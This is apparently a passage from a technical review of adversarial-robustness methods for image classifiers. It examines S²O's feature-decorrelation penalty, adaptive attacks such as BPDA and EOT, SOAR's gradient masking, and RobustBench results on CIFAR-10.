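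The weight matrices affect robustness more directly than the feature covariance does, because the Jacobian is a product of these matrices with some ReLU units switched off. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that a one-step ℓ2 attack lowered accuracy to 54.96% for an ordinary network and 43.39% for a compressed one with low-rank weights. The paper attributes the compressed network's lower accuracy to the wide spread of singular values in its compressed layers, and adds a penalty to narrow that spread.

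*Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness* (2023) provides some evidence for a link between feature correlations and robustness. It compares two five-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST and associates robustness with a feature correlation matrix that changes little under attack. Such a matrix can still contain strong correlations, so this supports preserving the correlations more than removing them.

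### Decorrelation or ordinary regularization?

S²O may simply act as a regularizer, keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely. Its gains would then come from reducing robust overfitting, and other regularizers might work just as well.

Decorrelation penalties have long been used as regularizers outside adversarial training. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) reviews several and notes that almost all rest on the idea that decorrelated or well-separated features improve test performance. The closest precedent is DeCov, which Cogswell and colleagues usually applied to fully connected layers near the end of the network, much like dropout, a standard regularizer that randomly switches off units during training.

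The S²O results fit this explanation fairly well. The penalty narrowed the robust generalization gap and usually raised clean accuracy. The share of correct predictions that survived an attack barely changed, though it should have risen if the penalty mainly made the features harder to attack.

The two explanations can both be true, because S²O may regularize the network by decorrelating its features. It is unclear whether decorrelation does more than another regularizer that narrows the gap equally. On ResNet-18, S²O also improved TRADES+AWP, which already includes a strong regularizer, but this doesn't settle the question because two ordinary regularizers can also add to each other's effect.

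Weight decay would be a natural control. It shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and Jin and colleagues kept it fixed at 0.0005 when they trained residual networks from scratch. An experimenter could increase it until plain adversarial training has the same 6.39-point gap that S²O had at α = 0.1, then compare the two under AutoAttack. If their accuracy were equal, there would be little reason to credit decorrelation. Early stopping tuned to the same gap would be a second control. In both cases the experimenter should measure the gap with AutoAttack as well as PGD-20.

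Weight decay and early stopping are both imperfect controls. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and argues that this can make networks more vulnerable. S²O could therefore outperform weight decay because weight decay itself increases vulnerability. Early stopping avoids that problem but leaves the network less trained.

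A more specific test would use a sham penalty that pushes the same feature correlations towards randomly chosen values instead of zero, with its strength set to produce the same gap. If this raised AutoAttack accuracy as much as S²O does, the benefit would come from restraining the features in general. The experimenter should also measure the feature correlations in every network to check that only S²O lowered them.

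Jin and colleagues report none of these controls in either paper, and no other group appears to have run them. The experiments would need several training runs of each method because the expected differences are only about 1 point. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, eight runs of each method would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.2 points.

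## Testing whether a gain survives adaptive attacks

S²O usually adds about 1 point of accuracy under AutoAttack. A gain that small is real only if the attack came about equally close to the worst case on the networks trained with and without S²O. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it can't exploit weaknesses specific to one defence. Athalye and colleagues ask for an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence after that defence is complete. If the defence changes afterwards, the attacker has to start again.

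### What remains of the defence at test time

S²O applies its penalty only during training, so the trained model is an ordinary residual network or vision transformer, and anyone with the weights can compute its gradients exactly. The same is true of ATDA and SGR. Adapting an attack to such a network means finding the loss function, step size, number of steps and number of random restarts that work best on it. The attacker should also run query-based attacks, in case gradient-based ones miss adversarial examples.

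The choice of loss can greatly affect an attack. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose one altered image lowers that probability to 0.40 and gives two other classes 0.30 each, while another lowers it to 0.45 and gives one other class 0.55. The first image has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 versus 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and they blame inconsistent losses for many failed evaluations. The highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score is a consistent loss.

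They also describe an attack on features, in which the attacker picks a clean image from another class and alters the input until its features match that image's. This would be a natural test for S²O, because the penalty acts on the features entering the last layer. Jin and colleagues don't appear to have tried it.

A randomized model such as WCA keeps its defence switched on, so the attacker needs expectation over transformation. If f_r(x) is the output for one random draw r, EOT estimates the gradient of the average output from n draws:

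$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.1 over the noise but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient. If the variation is normal, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 50 draws raises this to 76%, and 100 draws to 84%.

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack such defences. The attacker runs the image forward through the real network, including that step. When computing the gradient, the attacker replaces the step with a similar function that has a useful gradient, often the identity.

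*MeanSparse* is a good example, and it is related to the covariance methods because it uses the mean and standard deviation of the features. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) insert an operation before each activation function in an adversarially trained network. If a feature lies within α standard deviations of its channel's mean, the operation replaces it with the mean. The researchers argue that these small variations carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them.

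If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and α is 0.2, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2. For a feature at 2.08, the gradient through the operation is zero, although an increase of 0.03 would make the output jump from 2 to 2.11. An ordinary gradient attack therefore gets no signal from this feature. With BPDA, the attacker treats the operation as if it had a slope of 1 and can push the feature across the threshold.

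### The order of tests

Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with attacks close to plain gradient descent and adding complexity only when these fail. For a defence that claims a small gain, a reasonable order would be:

1. Look for random steps and steps without useful gradients, and add EOT or BPDA where needed.
2. Run PGD with several losses, and increase the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
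3. Run AutoAttack and report its four attacks separately as well as together.
4. Run a long query-based attack, and transfer adversarial images from other networks, including the baseline.
5. Repeat the strongest attack with larger budgets until accuracy falls to zero.
6. Use anything odd in these results to design an attack for this defence.

The baseline needs the same tests, run with the same effort, because the claim is about the difference between it and the new method. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy against the best attack on each image, so an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack leaves 55% accuracy and another leaves 54%, but they succeed on partly different images, the combined accuracy might be 49%. Croce and Hein give this as one reason AutoAttack combines several attacks.

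If a query-based or transfer attack beats a direct gradient-based one, that can be a sign of gradient masking. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps, the attack hasn't converged. If accuracy stays well above zero at a very large perturbation budget, the attack is missing adversarial images that must exist.

Masking can also do harm during training. If the training attack can't reliably find adversarial images, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues give this as the reason many defences weaken adversarial training. The same could happen with any penalty that makes PGD less effective. It is one possible reason why S²O at α = 0.3 did slightly worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, though nobody has tested that explanation.

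### SOAR: a penalty that passed PGD

SOAR shows how badly PGD can overstate the effect of a training penalty, even when the final network is fully differentiable. Ma and colleagues replace the attacker's worst-case loss with its second-order Taylor approximation and derive an upper bound on that approximation over the whole budget. The resulting penalty is

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\;\|\mathbf{H}z\|_2$$

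where d is the number of input values, z is a random vector, and **H** is a matrix that combines the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The product **H**z needs only gradients at two nearby points, so training never has to build the full Hessian. The bound applies to the approximation, however, and the true loss can be much higher.

Their first version failed because it computed the penalty at the clean image. In a two-class linear classifier that gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks the gradient 50-fold and the curvature about 25-fold. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming extremely confident. The network trained this way had 89.24% accuracy under direct PGD-20 but only 2.86% on PGD images transferred from an ordinary network.

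Ma and colleagues fixed this by moving the image one PGD step with half the budget, then computing the penalty at that point for the other half. They applied the method to ResNet-10, a small residual network, without batch normalization. The table shows the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. APGD is the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and SimBA is another query-based attack.

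| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64 | 75.61 | 87.95 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86 | 45.38 | 56.06 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 42.17 | 45.16 | 54.69 |
| SimBA | 47.27 | 47.67 | 68.57 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 41.57 | 44.69 | 53.40 |
| APGD, score difference, targeted | 38.99 | 40.27 | 18.25 |
| FAB, targeted | 39.68 | 40.64 | 20.22 |
| Square Attack | 47.84 | 46.16 | 35.94 |

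Under PGD-20, SOAR is 13 points more accurate than adversarial training. But when the attacker changes the loss and targets specific wrong classes, SOAR's accuracy falls to 18.25%, while adversarial training loses only a few points. Ma and colleagues report the four parts of AutoAttack separately. The full ensemble counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four, so SOAR's accuracy there is at most 18.25%.

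Some of the usual checks would not have revealed this. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. SimBA, which uses no gradients, was much weaker than PGD, as expected for a sound defence. But Square Attack exposed the problem, since it beat cross-entropy APGD by 17 points on SOAR but was weaker than APGD on the other two networks. One query-based attack is therefore not enough to rule out masking.

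Testing with larger budgets would also have cast doubt on SOAR's gain. Under 100-step ℓ2 PGD, increasing the budget from 1.0 to 1.74 lowered accuracy from 47.53% to 28.09% for adversarial training, but only from 60.90% to 56.89% for SOAR. The targeted score-difference attack at 1.74 reduced SOAR's accuracy to 0.97%.

Ma and colleagues offer three possible explanations. SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use cross-entropy, it may still mask gradients to some extent, or the Taylor approximation may be too inaccurate at 8/255. The first two fit the table well but are hard to separate, because both would produce a network on which only cross-entropy misleads the attacker. In support of the third, they point out that SOAR does better at 4/255. But even there, its accuracy under the targeted score-difference attack was 52.64%, compared with 60.11% for adversarial training, so a poor approximation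 at large distances can't be the whole problem.

They also argue that SOAR isn't a failed defence, because query-based attacks didn't reduce its accuracy to zero. That is partly fair, since an undefended network would do much worse than 18%. But SOAR was meant as an alternative to adversarial training, which is much more robust by this measure.

S²O is safer than SOAR because it keeps the adversarial training loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 6.8 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack with S²O and by 5.7 points without it. So there is no hidden collapse like SOAR's in this network, although a problem of about 1 point is still possible.

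### S²O's BPDA test

Jin and colleagues include a 20-iteration BPDA attack as further evidence of robustness. The table compares it with their other attacks on the same kind of network, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training (AT).

| Attack | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, AT + S²O | CIFAR-100, AT | CIFAR-100, AT + S²O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 83.65 | 58.02 | 58.45 |
| BPDA | 75.62 | 78.87 | 51.37 | 54.01 |
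| FGSM, transferred | 64.32 | 65.63 | 38.55 | 39.68 |
| PGD-20, transferred | 62.63 | 63.87 | 37.36 | 38.60 |
| PGD-20, direct | 52.77 | 55.11 | 28.02 | 30.58 |

BPDA replaces gradients that the attacker can't compute, and an S²O network has no such gradients. With nothing to replace, BPDA is the same as PGD, so it should give about the same accuracy with the same budget, loss and step size. But a network trained with plain adversarial training has 75.62% accuracy under BPDA and 52.77% under PGD-20. The BPDA attack was even weaker than a single FGSM step computed on a different network.

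An attack with full access to the network shouldn't do worse than one with no access. Perhaps Jin and colleagues replaced a part of the network that already had usable gradients, which would point the attack in the wrong direction. They describe BPDA as approximating the gradient of the "defense function" but don't say what that function is for S²O.

The BPDA gains of 3.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.64 on CIFAR-100 are larger than the AutoAttack gain of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, but they add little evidence because the BPDA attack was weak. It made the baseline misclassify only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 11% of the CIFAR-100 images that the baseline had classified correctly. The 2026 paper doesn't include separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks or results for a series of larger budgets, which would have been useful checks.

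### How far published figures have fallen

Robustness claims have often failed under stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues at least partly broke seven of nine defences, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen they tried, and AutoAttack lowered nearly every published robustness figure that Croce and Hein checked.

The thirteen defences all came from leading conferences, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked. The attackers needed no new techniques, which is why they call the problem "methodological rather than technical". But they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences in general fail.

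RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each robust model's AutoAttack accuracy and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. Its CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 had 98 robust models in April 2026. For 16 of them, another attack had brought accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, by less than 0.4 points in 12 cases.

The other four fell further:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
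|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 |

Each of these defences adds an unusual component that remains at test time. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. K-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest values in a layer, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. The attack on the neural ODE defence transferred adversarial images from the network that the defence was built on.

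MeanSparse is the most relevant case because its claimed gain is close to S²O's. Amini and colleagues reported that it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 1.57 points. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The second network's accuracy also fell slightly below the 71.07% it had without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a claimed gain of 2.11 points became a loss of about 0.4, according to RobustBench. So AutoAttack can show a gain of this size for a method that slightly reduces robustness.

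There is more reason to trust AutoAttack's results on ordinary networks. For 11 of the 98 models, the original evaluation combined AutoAttack with a further attack that targets each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 points, so the further attack found little that AutoAttack had missed. S²O also produces an ordinary network, and its typical gain is several times larger than 0.13 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because these 11 models weren't trained with a covariance penalty, and for most of the others nobody has recorded any attack beyond AutoAttack.

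Two regularization methods are near the bottom of the AutoAttack list. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks has 0.26% accuracy, and Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness has 1.35%. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did far better, at 38.50%. Ma and colleagues quote its original PGD-20 accuracy as 41.40%, for a network with almost the same clean accuracy, so a method that penalizes second derivatives can keep most of its measured robustness under AutoAttack, unlike SOAR.

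### The leading results in 2026

The highest confirmed accuracy on the April 2026 list is 73.71%, achieved by a model from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The researchers reached it mainly through scale. They measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images, and used these relationships to decide how to allocate computation. They found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than their level of robustness required.

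A few entries from RobustBench show how the record rose:

| Method | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| Better diffusion models (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
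| Better diffusion models (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Changes to the training objective produced large gains early on, with TRADES and AWP together adding 12 points. Since then, most of the progress has come with larger networks and generated images. A newer loss function, the decoupled Kullback–Leibler divergence, reached 67.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million generated images, only 0.42 points more than the 2023 result with the same type of network and number of images. S²O produced similarly small gains of 0.2 to 0.4 points on models trained with generated images.

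Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%, and they consider it impractical to go far beyond their own result by scaling alone. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer looked like their labeled class, so a classifier shouldn't be expected to get them right. If these estimates are correct, accuracy on this test can improve by about 16 more points, rather than 26.

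The list may not reflect the most recent work. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the clean accuracy of the same 98 models, gives their publication dates as 2018 to 2024. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims to make leading models more robust by changing only the network's final classifier. The new classifier compares an image's features with class prototypes, some of which it computes from the predictions for the current batch.

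This makes the output jump when a prediction changes, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. Wang therefore attacks several substitute models that have usable gradients, including the network with its original classifier, and tests the defence on the resulting images. This is the right kind of test, but Wang designed both the defence and the attack. MeanSparse is a good reason to wait for an independent attack before counting such a gain.

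### Have outsiders attacked a covariance method?

No covariance method appears to have faced an attack that outsiders designed specifically for it. None of the 98 entries on the RobustBench list is for S²O, ATDA, SGR or WCA.

ATDA held up in an outside test with AutoAttack at 4/255, but AutoAttack is a general attack. The retrained versions of ATDA that did badly faced only ordinary PGD. An attack adapted to WCA's erratic loss greatly lowered its accuracy, but that attack came from the group behind WCA and was aimed at randomized defences in general. Every published attack on S²O comes from Jin and colleagues.

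An outside group could test an S²O network and its baseline with a 100-step attack toward each of the nine wrong classes, using less than a fifth of the computation needed to train one of the networks. On 10,000 images, the attack takes 9 million forward and backward passes per network. Adversarial training for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, with 10 attack steps and one weight update each time, takes about 110 million. The most informative targets would be the ResNet-18 models on SVHN, where the transfer results already suggest that PGD-20 overstates S²O's gain.
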